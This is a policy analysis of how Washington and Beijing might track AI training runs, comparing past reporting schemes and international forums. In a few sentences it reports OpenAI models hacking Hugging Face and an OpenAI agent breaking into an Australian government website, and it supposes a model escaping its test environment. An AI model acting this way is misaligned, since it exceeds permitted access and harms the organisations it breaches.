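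US regulators are also less independent than critics of China imply. The Bureau of Industry and Security answers to the president through the Commerce Secretary, and a new president removed the legal basis for US training-run reports on his first day in office. The clearer difference is that China has fewer people besides regulators who could expose a false report.

China's lack of an independent regulator makes outside checks more important, but it does not make credible reporting impossible. It may do more to discourage foreign companies from reporting. If an American developer's reports reached the CAC, no Chinese court would protect them from the intelligence services, and no disclosure rule would let the developer find out who had read them.

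### Competitors and trade secrets

Chinese developers also have to worry about what they would reveal to each other. If a register showed that Moonshot had begun a 90-day run on January 1, its rivals would know roughly when to expect its next model. The chip and FLOP figures would help them judge how efficiently Moonshot trains.

A company that publishes a model's weights can still keep some details of its training secret, such as which experiments failed. If it also publishes its token count, it reveals little more by reporting the FLOP total after release, but much more by reporting during the run, when an authority most needs the information.

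American companies are just as secretive. In 2023, OpenAI left GPT-4's size, hardware and training compute out of its technical report, citing competition as well as safety. In 2024, French experts warned President Macron that the planned US reporting rules threatened privacy and trade secrets, and could "reinforce American dominance" by slowing AI development in other countries. Allison and Triolo suspected that the French startup Mistral AI had some influence on this view, but thought that Japan and other US allies probably shared the concern.

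Companies are often more willing to report to an authority closer to home. European law now requires developers to notify the European Commission of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Mistral signed the code of practice that accompanies those rules, although Meta refused. Chinese companies give the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) details of their models that they would not send to the US government. A French developer that reported to the US government would mainly have risked its trade secrets, while a Chinese developer could also lose its chips and be fined at home for sending the report.

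## Does it matter whether the scheme comes from Washington?

In 2024, Allison and Triolo predicted that Beijing would be more likely to accept know-your-customer rules for cloud companies as part of a multilateral approach to AI safety than if the rules came directly from Washington. They did not say how much more likely, and they added that even the multilateral version would be "a significant challenge".

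It also does not define "directly from Washington." In its preferred system, developers would report to their own governments, which would share selected information on agreed terms. American cloud companies would confirm that a customer had filed a report, but would not routinely send the details to the US government. This system differs from the Commerce Department's proposal in both who writes the rules and who sees the data, so if Beijing accepted one and refused the other, either difference could be the reason.

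A scheme can be American in at least four ways. Americans may draft the text. The US government may receive the information, and it may be able to punish those who don't comply. American politicians may also take the credit, which makes the scheme harder for a Chinese leader to defend at home.

In 2024, US allies had reason to worry mainly about the data and the penalties. Allison and Triolo expected foreign governments to compare the cloud rules with the CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law that helps American courts get data from servers abroad and that caused an outcry in France. The US surveillance revealed by Edward Snowden still caused resentment in Europe. Governments might also dislike that Washington could order Amazon or Microsoft to cut off one of their companies without explaining how it reached that decision. The Netherlands and Japan had already resented American pressure to restrict their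 sales of chipmaking machines. If close allies react like this, hostility between Washington and Beijing can't fully explain China's reaction.

### Beijing's response to the November 2026 rule

The remote-access rule, which requires licenses for chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, drew two official responses on November 17, the day after it was announced. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on November 17, 2026* (2026) records Guo calling it "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", the second term being Beijing's name for US rules that bind companies outside the United States. Guo also accused Washington of stretching the concept of national security, interfering in China's trade with other countries, and going after China's high-tech industry. Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"*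 (2026) words the last accusation slightly more strongly, saying Washington is "unjustifiably suppressing" the industry.

The Commerce Ministry made similar complaints that evening and threatened countermeasures, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The ministry said the rule departed from an understanding between the two presidents and asked Washington to return to consultation. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *China warns US of countermeasures over new AI chip remote access curbs* that Xi Jinping was to host Donald Trump in Shenzhen within days, and that the two countries' trade truce was due to end in January.

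Only the complaint about long-arm jurisdiction depends on who made the rule. In Beijing's view, Washington has no right to decide whom a Malaysian data center may serve. If Malaysia's parliament had passed the same rule, that objection would disappear, but Chinese companies would still lose the chips and Beijing would still have most of its other complaints. The complaint about the presidents' understanding is about Washington acting alone, so it would not apply to an American draft that Beijing had negotiated and accepted.

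China's Commerce Ministry seems able to distinguish American policies that help China from those that hurt it. At an earlier briefing, on June 4, spokesperson He Yongqian demanded an end to "discriminatory measures against China" after Washington confirmed that its chip controls covered Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. According to Xinhua's June report, He also used the briefing to welcome a planned US-China trade council that would discuss equal tariff cuts, calling it a step in the right direction for US tariff policy.

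However, these statements are weak evidence of motive. Chinese spokespeople use the phrase about stretching national security in response to almost any American restriction, including October's ban on DeepSeek in US government agencies. And a ministry that objected to a rule simply because it was American would probably call the rule unfair instead, since that is a more persuasive argument.

American politicians make the question of credit harder. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release doesn't name China. But in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), chairman John Moolenaar welcomed the rule as "a message to the CCP" and said that the best chips were not for sale to "our foremost enemy". A Chinese official who favored cooperating with an American scheme would have to explain statements like these to colleagues.

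China's preference for multilateral bodies is also less strict than its diplomats suggest. After China, Russia and the United States held a three-way summit in Shenzhen, a Turkish news agency asked whether such meetings might weaken international organizations that include everyone else. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on November 23, 2026* (2026) records the answer that all countries are equal and that China would continue to practice "true multilateralism". But the three leaders had just issued a joint declaration, so Beijing evidently does not mind making agreements directly with Washington if it helps write them.

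### Two ways of reporting bank accounts

The closest parallel to cloud KYC is in tax, where Washington and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a club of mostly rich countries, each built a system that requires banks to report on foreign customers. China dealt with both within two years.

The American scheme came first. Under a 2010 law known as FATCA, foreign banks must report accounts held by US taxpayers to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority. According to the US Treasury's *Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act*, they must also report accounts held by foreign companies in which US taxpayers have a substantial stake. A bank therefore has to find out who owns the companies that hold its accounts, as a cloud company would have to do with its customers under the KYC proposals.

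Banks that refused would lose 30% of certain payments from the United States, such as interest and dividends, starting on July 1, 2014. If a Chinese bank that refused bought $100 million of new American bonds paying 4% a year, the penalty would take $1.2 million of its $4 million in annual interest. Chinese law didn't let banks send customers' details straight to the IRS, so banks risked breaking either Chinese or American rules.

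China reached a FATCA agreement "in substance" on June 26, 2014, days before the penalty began. It used Model 1, under which banks would report only to a Chinese authority, which would then deal with the IRS, according to the Chinese law firm King & Wood Mallesons. The IRS's *FATCA information for governments* lists removing domestic legal obstacles among the benefits of such agreements. The same arrangement could let companies report training runs without violating Article 36 of China's Data Security Law, which restricts what they can give foreign law enforcement.

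The threat clearly helped. The South China Morning Post's *Beijing to back United States over new Fatca law against tax evasion* reported that the deal meant Chinese financial institutions no longer risked blacklisting and penalties. The deal also suited Beijing's campaign against corruption, because officials who had stolen money often kept it abroad.

It was less clear whether China would get any data in return. China Briefing's *China Agrees to FATCA Compliance* said Chinese authorities would get information on their own taxpayers, and CTMfile's *FATCA agreements were signed in Asia-Pacific before deadline* reported that analysts suspected a reciprocity clause had prompted China to agree. But BakerHostetler's *China and U.S. Conclude FATCA IGA In Substance* (2014) noted that the Treasury hadn't said whether the agreement would be reciprocal.

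China may never have completed the deal. Taxes for Expats' *Which countries does the IRS have a FATCA agreement with* lists it among eight countries with finalized agreements that are not yet active. The IRS treats banks in countries with an "agreement in substance" much like banks covered by a signed one, so Chinese banks could escape the penalty while Beijing put off the formal commitment. Hong Kong went further and signed its own agreement in November 2014, *FATCA Agreement Hong Kong* (2014), under which banks there report directly to the IRS. Hong Kong is part of China, but as a financial center it depends on access to dollars.

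The OECD's system, the Common Reporting Standard, borrows much of its design from Model 1. Banks report foreign customers to their own tax authority, which exchanges the information with the customers' home countries. China joined in December 2015. China Briefing's *China Regulatory Brief* reported that it was the 77th jurisdiction to do so and that the State Council, China's cabinet, had approved the commitment. The OECD's *Signatories of the Multilateral Competent Authority Agreement* (2025) gives September 2018 as the date for the first exchange by China, including Hong Kong and Macau. The list also includes Russia, India and all the main European economies, but not the United States.

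Beijing committed itself more fully to the OECD's version than to Washington's, which seems to support Allison and Triolo. But the OECD's version also guaranteed China information about its own citizens' foreign accounts, and it did not depend on a 30% penalty controlled by another government. Any of these differences could explain the result. The comparison rules out only one explanation, an objection to American ideas as such, because the standard China joined was largely an American design with a different organization in charge.

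### Boarding ships and inspecting ports

Shipping is a cleaner test because the United States started two schemes within 18 months of each other, and China joined one of them.

In May 2003, President George W. Bush announced the Proliferation Security Initiative. Governments that endorse it promise to stop shipments of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and related materials, which can include boarding ships at sea. The initiative has no treaty or headquarters. More than 100 countries have endorsed it, but China has not. The Chinese foreign ministry said it shared the initiative's aim but feared that interceptions might go beyond what international law allowed.

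China had a particular reason for concern because in 1993 the United States accused a Chinese cargo ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. The ship was stuck in and around the Persian Gulf for weeks until inspectors in a Saudi port searched it and found none of the chemicals. Washington refused to apologize. After that experience, China would want to know who decides that a ship looks suspicious and what happens when an accusation is false.

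The UN Security Council dealt with the same danger in Resolution 1540, which it adopted unanimously in April 2004. The resolution requires every country to outlaw the supply of such weapons to terrorists and other non-state groups, control its exports and borders, and report its measures to a Council committee. Bush had called for such a resolution the previous September, and American diplomats did much of the drafting. China voted for it and filed its first report in October 2004.

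But China first insisted on a change. Earlier drafts mentioned interdiction, the stopping and searching of shipments. China objected to this power in the UN resolution, just as it had in Bush's initiative. The sponsors removed the word, and the final text asks countries to cooperate against trafficking in ways consistent with their own laws and international law. China then voted in favor, even though the drafting was American. The forum still mattered, because China's permanent seat gave it a veto over the text and over any later sanctions.

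The US customs service launched Washington's other shipping scheme, the Container Security Initiative, in January 2002 to find dangerous cargo before it left for America. The scheme had no UN label. American officers work in foreign ports, study shipping data, and ask the local customs service to scan or open suspicious containers. Hong Kong joined in 2002. Mainland China signed in July 2003, two months after Bush announced the Proliferation Security Initiative, and the program began operating in Shanghai and Shenzhen in 2005.

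So within a few months China accepted American officers in its ports but stayed out of an American scheme for boarding ships. Washington had drafted both schemes to stop the same kinds of weapons. The difference was who had the power to search. In Shanghai, American officers can only ask Chinese officers to open a container.

China also had a commercial reason to agree. Containers that officers had checked before departure could pass through American ports faster, and if terrorists used a container in an attack, ports in the program could expect to resume trade sooner than others. A port that stayed out risked losing business to its neighbors. In return, Washington let participating countries send officers to American ports, but keeping trade moving probably mattered much more to China, whose exporters were shipping millions of containers to the United States.

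### Auditors and exported goods

China agreed to port inspections when its relations with Washington were much better. The 2022 agreement on audit firms is more relevant to AI because it was reached after relations had worsened.

American law requires the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect the firms that audit companies listed on US stock exchanges, wherever those firms are. For more than a decade, Beijing refused the board full access, citing sovereignty and state secrets. A Chinese securities law that took effect in March 2020 tightened the restrictions by barring foreign regulators from gathering evidence directly in China and requiring official approval before anyone sent them securities documents.

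In December 2020, Congress passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act, which bars a company's shares from trading in the United States if the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board cannot inspect its auditor for three years in a row. The law put well over a hundred Chinese companies, including Alibaba, at risk.

The two sides signed an agreement on August 26, 2022, that let the board choose which firms and audits to inspect, see complete working papers, and question the staff. Its inspectors could view certain sensitive information but not copy it. More than 30 inspectors then spent nine weeks in Hong Kong reviewing eight audits by KPMG's mainland firm and PwC's Hong Kong firm. In December, the board announced that it had obtained full access for the first time. The following May, it reported serious deficiencies in seven of the eight audits. Later in 2023, it fined PwC's mainland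 and Hong Kong firms a combined $7 million because staff had shared answers on training tests.

In this case, Washington wrote the rule, received the information and punished Chinese firms, and Beijing let this continue. The two governments described the agreement differently, and each could present it at home as a success. The American board stressed that it alone would choose what to inspect. China's securities regulator stressed that the terms applied equally to both sides, so it could also inspect American firms, and that the Americans would get documents and conduct interviews through Chinese regulators.

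Beijing may also have limited what the inspectors could find. Two weeks before the signing, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and the insurer China Life, announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. The companies gave commercial reasons, but some analysts suspected that Beijing wanted to keep their records from the inspectors before it opened other companies' records.

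End-use checks are even more relevant, because the Bureau of Industry and Security, which issued the November 2026 rule, also performs them. Its officers visit foreign buyers to confirm that American goods are at their documented locations and are being used as promised. Under a 2004 arrangement, the Chinese Commerce Ministry schedules the visits in China and sends an official along.

The ministry can therefore block a check by not scheduling it, and for about two years before late 2022 it scheduled hardly any. In October 2022, the Bureau set a deadline. If a government prevented a check for 60 days, the buyer would go on the Unverified List, which makes American goods harder to get. After another 60 days, the buyer could go on the Entity List, which requires a license for most American goods. The ministry soon allowed checks again. That December, the Bureau took about 25 Chinese organizations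 off the Unverified List because it had been able to check them, and it removed another 27 in August 2023.

The list was a threat, but a buyer could get off it and regain normal access to American goods by letting the inspectors in and passing their checks. The remote-access rule gives Chinese companies no comparable way out of its license requirement.

### A test outside Washington

If the main obstacle were that the scheme comes from the United States, Chinese developers should be more willing to report to someone else. The European Union offers a test of this, but the results so far are unclear.

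The EU's AI Act gives developers two weeks to notify the European Commission once a model's training compute reaches 10^25 FLOP, or once they learn that it will. The duty can therefore begin before training ends. It applies to developers anywhere, but only for models they offer in the EU, including models with published weights. A developer outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. The act allowed the Commission to impose fines from August 2026, and gave developers of models released before August 2025 until August 2027 to comply.

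Some Chinese models probably qualify. Europeans can download Moonshot's Kimi K3, which would exceed the threshold even if Moonshot had trained it on half as much data as Cunningham assumed. So Moonshot should probably have notified the Commission. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max may qualify too.

Developers notify the Commission's AI Office and don't have to announce it publicly, so silence from Moonshot or Alibaba doesn't show that either company has failed to comply. Participation in the code of practice, a voluntary set of commitments for showing compliance, is easier to see. The Commission's first list of signatories, in August 2025, included about two dozen companies, among them OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Mistral, but no Chinese ones.

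That is some evidence against the idea that Chinese developers will join a scheme if it doesn't come from Washington. It isn't strong evidence, because Meta also refused to sign, and a company can comply with the act without signing the code. Chinese startups also earn much less in Europe than OpenAI or Google do and have less to gain from the Commission's goodwill. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alibaba, which had revenue of about $137 billion in the year to March 2025, that would be around $4 billion. A startup with no European office might doubt that the Commission could collect a fine.

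Chinese companies with large European businesses do report to Brussels on other matters. TikTok and Alibaba's shopping site AliExpress send it assessments of the risks on their platforms under a separate law, the Digital Services Act. But Beijing has accused Europe, as well as the United States, of long-arm jurisdiction, and has used its new regulations on foreign overreach to block European demands for information from Nuctech and JD.com.

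### How much does authorship explain?

| Scheme | Who wrote it | Who gets the information | Who can punish | What China did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FATCA | Washington | The IRS, through Beijing for mainland banks | Washington | Agreed in substance |
| Common Reporting Standard | OECD, on an American model | Customers' home tax authorities | Each government at home | Joined |
| Proliferation Security Initiative | Washington and partners | Participating governments | Governments that stop ships | Stayed out |
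| Resolution 1540 | Mainly Washington, with changes for China | A Security Council committee | The Security Council | Voted in favor |
| Container Security Initiative | Washington | US customs | Washington | Joined |
| Audit inspections | Washington, with negotiated terms | US audit board | Washington | Agreed |
| End-use checks | Washington, with negotiated terms | Bureau of Industry and Security | Washington | Agreed, with interruptions |
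| November 2026 rule | Washington | Bureau of Industry and Security | Washington | Threatened countermeasures |

Whether the United States drafted a scheme explains very little about whether China accepts it. China accepted American-drafted texts on ports and terrorism and an American design for tax reporting. Its own draft export controls use the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

Who receives the information and who can punish violations explain more, but neither is decisive. In the port, audit and end-use schemes, Washington received the information and could impose penalties, and China still cooperated. In each scheme, a Chinese agency acted as an intermediary between the Americans and the company, opening the container or accompanying the inspector. Beijing could therefore supervise what foreigners saw and, as the stalled end-use checks showed, stop cooperating.

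Cooperation also protected something valuable in every scheme that China accepted under pressure. Banks kept their full interest payments, ports kept their trade, companies kept their New York listings, and buyers could keep importing American goods. These cases are few, however, and none involved a technology that both governments consider decisive for military power. Beijing also has more ways to resist than it had in 2022, including its regulations on foreign overreach. Still, China accepted the audit agreement when relations were already poor, less than two months before Washington's first sweeping chip controls.

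Allison and Triolo's comparison is therefore probably right, mostly because a multilateral scheme would usually change where the reports go and who can act on them. Credit matters too, because it is easier for Xi Jinping to join a scheme he helped negotiate than one that a congressional committee calls a message to his party. But moving the scheme to another body without changing its terms would achieve little. If a UN committee forwarded every report of a training run to the Bureau of Industry and Security, a Chinese developer would have nearly as much to fear as before.

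The pressure that worked on banks and auditors would also be hard to repeat. In those cases, Washington threatened to take away something it was otherwise content for China to have. Advanced chips are what Chinese developers most want from the United States now, and the export controls exist to keep those chips from them. Threatening to withhold chips from companies that don't report will persuade few of them if Washington plans to withhold the chips anyway.

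## Which international body could run it?

No international body, as currently set up, could run a tracking framework. Nearly every country belongs to the United Nations, but its AI panel can't demand information from anyone, and the United States voted against appointing the panel's members. The groups with practical experience of testing models or collecting companies' reports don't include China. The United States and China are also building a bilateral channel, but what they have agreed so far covers incidents rather than training runs.

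In the system Allison and Triolo preferred, developers report to their own governments, so the international body would need no power over companies. It would only have to maintain a common threshold and reporting form, pass agreed information between governments, and give them a way to question reports that looked wrong. Its membership would matter more than its powers. Besides the United States and China, it would need the countries where Chinese companies rent chips, such as Malaysia, whose government has the clearest authority to ask a data center in Johor who its customers are.

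### The United Nations

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created two bodies by consensus, both limited to non-military AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity and publish a yearly report on the technology's risks and benefits. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual meeting for governments, companies and researchers. The Assembly scheduled its first two sessions for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027.

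The panel can study what developers publish, but it can't make them publish more. It could still help with tracking, for example by recommending a single way to count FLOP. Two of its members are American and two are Chinese, including Wang Jian, the founder of Alibaba Cloud. The General Assembly approved the membership in February 2026 by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay voting against.

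Beijing says it wants the UN in charge. On September 28, 2026, a reporter asked whether China's talks with the United States would be enough for global AI governance. Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reports that foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called for upholding the UN as the "main channel" while continuing to talk to Washington. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects similar official statements, including Xi Jinping's July speech on a "just and equitable" system. Beijing explained what it means by this in its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, which calls for respect for national sovereignty and an equal right for every country to develop and use AI, and opposes exclusive groups and technological monopolies that hold other countries back.

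The language on sovereignty fits a system in which companies report only to their own government. The language on equal access is harder for Washington to accept, because Beijing can use it to argue that a country that reports its training runs should also be able to buy the chips. China also has tactical reasons to prefer the UN. Developing countries have a majority in the General Assembly, no country has a veto there, and China gives up very little by supporting a body that can't inspect anyone.

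President Trump objects to global control of AI in principle. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that he told the General Assembly in September 2026 that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control the technology. Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) reports that he warned at his November meeting with Xi that regulation could hamper innovation. But a later president could return to the American position of 2024, when the United States and China each co-sponsored the other's AI resolution in the General Assembly.

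The UN Security Council could order every government to collect reports on training runs, much as it ordered them to control exports of weapons materials in Resolution 1540. The United States and China would both have to let such an order pass, since each has a veto.

On September 23, the heads of two American AI companies asked the Council for shared rules. According to Roytburg, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that governments start with small agreements every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. They would then build systems to verify each other's commitments, and after that a global system of alerts. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called for fast, shared reporting of incidents and said his company had slowed its own development before and would do so again.

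The verification step matters most for tracking, because others would want to check a government's promise to report its training runs. However, a Chinese official has reason to be wary of Amodei. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) notes that he also wants to prevent China from becoming the dominant AI power, and that Chinese leaders and state-backed media had dismissed his warnings as fearmongering meant to give the United States an advantage.

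Others at the same meeting worried about who would lose from safety rules. Pakistan warned against letting them become "instruments of denial of technology". Roytburg reads this as a criticism of American chip controls, or of rules that would favor a few top models over open ones. Clément Delangue, who runs the model-sharing site Hugging Face, told the Council that when OpenAI's models hacked his company, the safeguards on closed American models stopped his team from using them for defense. The team used an open Chinese model instead. He thought the concentration of AI in a few companies and countries was a bigger risk than powerful AI itself.

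Pakistan's warning fairly describes what the November 2026 chip rule does with customer information, but it is a much weaker objection to a register that governments could not use to deny anyone chips. Pakistan also told the Council that keeping human judgment and control over AI was the top priority, so its government does not seem to oppose safety rules in general.

### China's own organization

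Beijing launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in July 2026 with 29 member countries, none of them a major Western democracy. Pakistan is a founding member. The 29 presumably include China, since Asia Times (2026) counts 28 nations that formed AI partnerships with China at the Shanghai conference that month.

China presented the organization to developing countries as a way to share AI rather than let a few American companies dominate it. That is closer to a development agency than to a regulator, and there is no sign so far that the members have given it power to require information from developers. Most of the world's AI compute is in the United States, so a tracking framework run by the organization without the United States would cover less than an American scheme without China.

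The organization might still help in a smaller role. Many poorer governments have no officials who could review a report on a training run, and little reason to hire any. If the organization trained officials for them or gave their researchers access to compute, those countries would get something in return for reporting. The United States could refuse to join and still accept reports that the organization's members had prepared in a common format.

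### Summits, safety institutes and the G7

The AI summits have come closest to including everyone. At Bletchley Park in November 2023, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI. On the second day, a smaller group of governments, without China, met AI companies to discuss testing their models. At Seoul in 2024, Chinese officials attended but did not sign the ministers' statement. China signed the Paris declaration in 2025, but the United States and Britain refused. In February 2026, the United States and China both endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which is voluntary and covers much more than safety.

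The AI summits have no permanent staff, and their host and agenda change each time. They are a good place to announce a tracking framework, but another body would have to run it.

The international network of AI safety institutes has more suitable staff. Its ten founding members, which include the United States, Britain, Japan, Singapore, Kenya and the European Union, began working together in November 2024. They have since dropped "safety" from the network's name, but they still run joint tests of AI models and compare methods. The network can't compel a developer to report anything, but the European Union can, and the European Commission already receives notifications of runs above 10^25 FLOP.

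China is not a member of the international network of AI safety institutes. Its closest counterpart to the institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association, could join the technical work but has no power over companies' records. Existing members might also hesitate to discuss tests for dangerous abilities with people who advise the Chinese government. A common method for counting compute would be a better first project because it would be less sensitive.

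The G7, a group of seven rich democracies, has a reporting process. In 2023 it agreed on a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers, known as the Hiroshima process after that year's summit. In February 2025, the OECD opened a system through which companies publish reports on how they follow the code, and 20 organizations, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, had done so by April. Companies answer questions about how they manage risk, but not about a training run's total FLOP or start date. Because the reports are public, no company would use them to disclose secrets.

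China belongs to neither the G7 nor the OECD, but it adopted the OECD's standard for exchanging bank account information, which shows that it can accept OECD rules without being a member. The G20, which includes China, the United States, India, Indonesia and Brazil, helped by endorsing that standard in 2014. In 2019, the G20 also adopted AI principles drawn from the OECD's. More recently, China and the United States both signed the Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies at a G20 ministers' meeting in North Carolina, according to Domino Theory's *Where the U.S. and China Stand on AI Safety*.

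| Body | Members | Power to require information | Beijing | Washington | Third countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN panel and Global Dialogue | 40 experts; all UN members | None | Supports | Opposed the panel | Large majority in favor |
| UN Security Council | 15 countries, US and China permanent | Can bind all governments | Has a veto | Has a veto | Most have no vote |
| China-led organization | 29 countries, without the US | None known | Supports | Unlikely to join | Appeals to developing countries |
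| AI summits | Varies; US and China attend | None | Takes part | Takes part, rejects global rules | Broad attendance |
| Safety institute network | Ten founders, without China | None of its own | Outside | Founding member | Few developing countries |
| OECD and G7 | Mostly rich democracies | Voluntary reports | Outside, but uses the tax standard | Member | Few developing countries |
| G20 | 19 countries, the EU and the African Union | None | Member | Member, host in 2026 | Excludes Malaysia and Singapore |

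The G20 and the OECD together look the most promising of these for writing common rules, because they have already done so once, for the tax standard, with China taking part. This approach would not require a new organization, and governments could send each other the information directly. But the tax standard grew out of an American law that the US government was keen to enforce. The present administration has shown no comparable interest in a worldwide register of training runs, and the G20 can't proceed without US support.

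### The talks between Washington and Beijing

The two governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva on May 14, 2024. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* describes this as a meeting for "setting up the table" that produced no major agreement. They held no second round under President Biden. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University called it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without official talks.

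Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that Trump and Xi agreed to restart the talks when they met in Beijing in May 2026. The new series began in the United States that September, as part of a round of trade negotiations in the days before Xi's visit to Washington. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes the Chinese Commerce Ministry calling it the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism, which is why some coverage called it their first AI dialogue of any kind. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng and proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents affecting national security.

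Trump's own comments seemed at odds with the proposal his officials had just made. Roytburg reports that on September 24 Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", said China agreed, and added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the Justice Department. Hours later, Xi stood beside him and said that AI must always remain under human control.

The two governments then published nearly identical texts, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* sets side by side. In both, they established a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and agreed to create a communication channel for incidents. The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026", and the Chinese text "in November 2026". According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the White House also said both sides had agreed to use Trump's term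 "super intelligence". The Chinese text, however, calls the technology AI throughout.

Neither text defined what counted as an incident. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear what would be serious enough to raise through the channel, or what each side would tell the other.

In a speech in New York on November 10, Bessent said the channel would carry prompt alerts about serious incidents involving either country's models. He also expected the two sides to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) points out that he gave no start date and did not explain how anyone would handle an alert. A week later,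 nobody had said publicly who would staff the channel, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, three days after Washington announced its rule on renting chips abroad. They talked for about an hour, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has one sentence on AI, in which Xi calls for closer communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports agreement on "minimum guardrails" without explaining what they were.

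The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Xinhua's account does not mention this agreement. The agreement would go further than the one Xi made with President Biden in November 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons.

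### Did the November exchange take place?

Neither government appears to have announced a separate AI session in November. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) described the promised exchange as an AI-specific dialogue, which suggests a meeting of officials. The Korea Times took the phrase to mean the presidents' own meeting in Shenzhen. If so, the two governments kept their promise with a conversation that also covered tariffs, farm products, Iran and Taiwan. Officials may also have met privately, but there is no public evidence of it as of December 5, 2026.

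Neither government has announced anything about training runs. The published commitments don't mention compute, cloud customers or notice before a run. Testing models before release comes closest, but a model is ready for those tests only after most of its training. A government might use the incident channel to report a run if a model broke out of its test environment during training, so each government would learn about the other's runs only when one had gone badly wrong.

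### From alerts to reports

An incident channel and a tracking framework would both need a named office on each side, a secure connection and agreed definitions. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that without agencies that can evaluate models and define thresholds, an agreement between leaders produces "a channel rather than a process". The current arrangement has this weakness because the US Treasury and the Chinese Commerce Ministry lead or announce the talks, and neither runs a register of training runs. The Commerce Ministry may soon receive some FLOP totals through China's draft export controls, but the Cyberspace Administration and the industry ministry have more of the relevant records.

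Experts disagree about how much these talks should cover. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) recommends a modest exchange of technical practices, with technical experts joining senior officials because the Geneva meeting had stalled. It would exclude export controls, open-source policy and access to American models from the talks. Excluding export controls would protect the talks from the chip dispute, but it would also rule out the discussion that a tracking framework needs most, since Chinese developers want to know whether Washington will use their reports to deny them chips. The trade negotiators have the authority to discuss that, but if they handled AI, a quarrel over tariffs could stop the AI talks too.

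Godek and Elmgren propose a different model in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*. Their standing dialogue would be based partly on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which American and Chinese officers have met since 1998 to discuss encounters between their ships and aircraft. They argue that such talks last when the meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides benefit. The maritime talks have lasted, with interruptions. China canceled them in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House, visited Taiwan, and they resumed only in 2024.

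Routine reports would have an advantage over a hotline. If a hotline is silent for a year, neither government can easily tell whether nothing has happened or the other doesn't intend to use it. If each government had to send the other a short notice every month, even when it had no new runs to list, a missing notice would immediately show that something was wrong.

The United States and China could probably settle the main terms faster between themselves than in a meeting of 190 countries. But a bilateral arrangement would leave out governments with a direct interest. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website, and Australia would not have received a warning through a channel between Washington and Beijing. Malaysia would have little reason to collect records from its data centers for a register it could not read, and Pakistan would have more reason for its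 suspicion that safety rules protect the countries already ahead. If Washington and Beijing ever agreed on a reporting form, they could take it to the G20 and ask the OECD to maintain it, with a version open to any government willing to report.

Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. AsiaOne lists tariff cuts and the trade truce as the subjects for that meeting.

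## How could training runs be reported and checked without exposing secrets?

In the national reporting system that Allison and Triolo preferred, most of a developer's secrets could stay with its own government. Other governments would receive only selected facts, and cloud companies would confirm only that a customer had filed a notice. This system would protect secrets well but give other governments almost nothing to check.

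### Who learns what

Suppose a startup in Hangzhou wants to train a model on chips it rents in Malaysia, and both countries have joined the framework. The startup first sends a notice to the Chinese authority. Allison and Triolo did not design a form for this notice, but the authority might require much the same details as the US Commerce Department's 2024 proposal. It could then give the startup a receipt number to pass on to the Malaysian data center.

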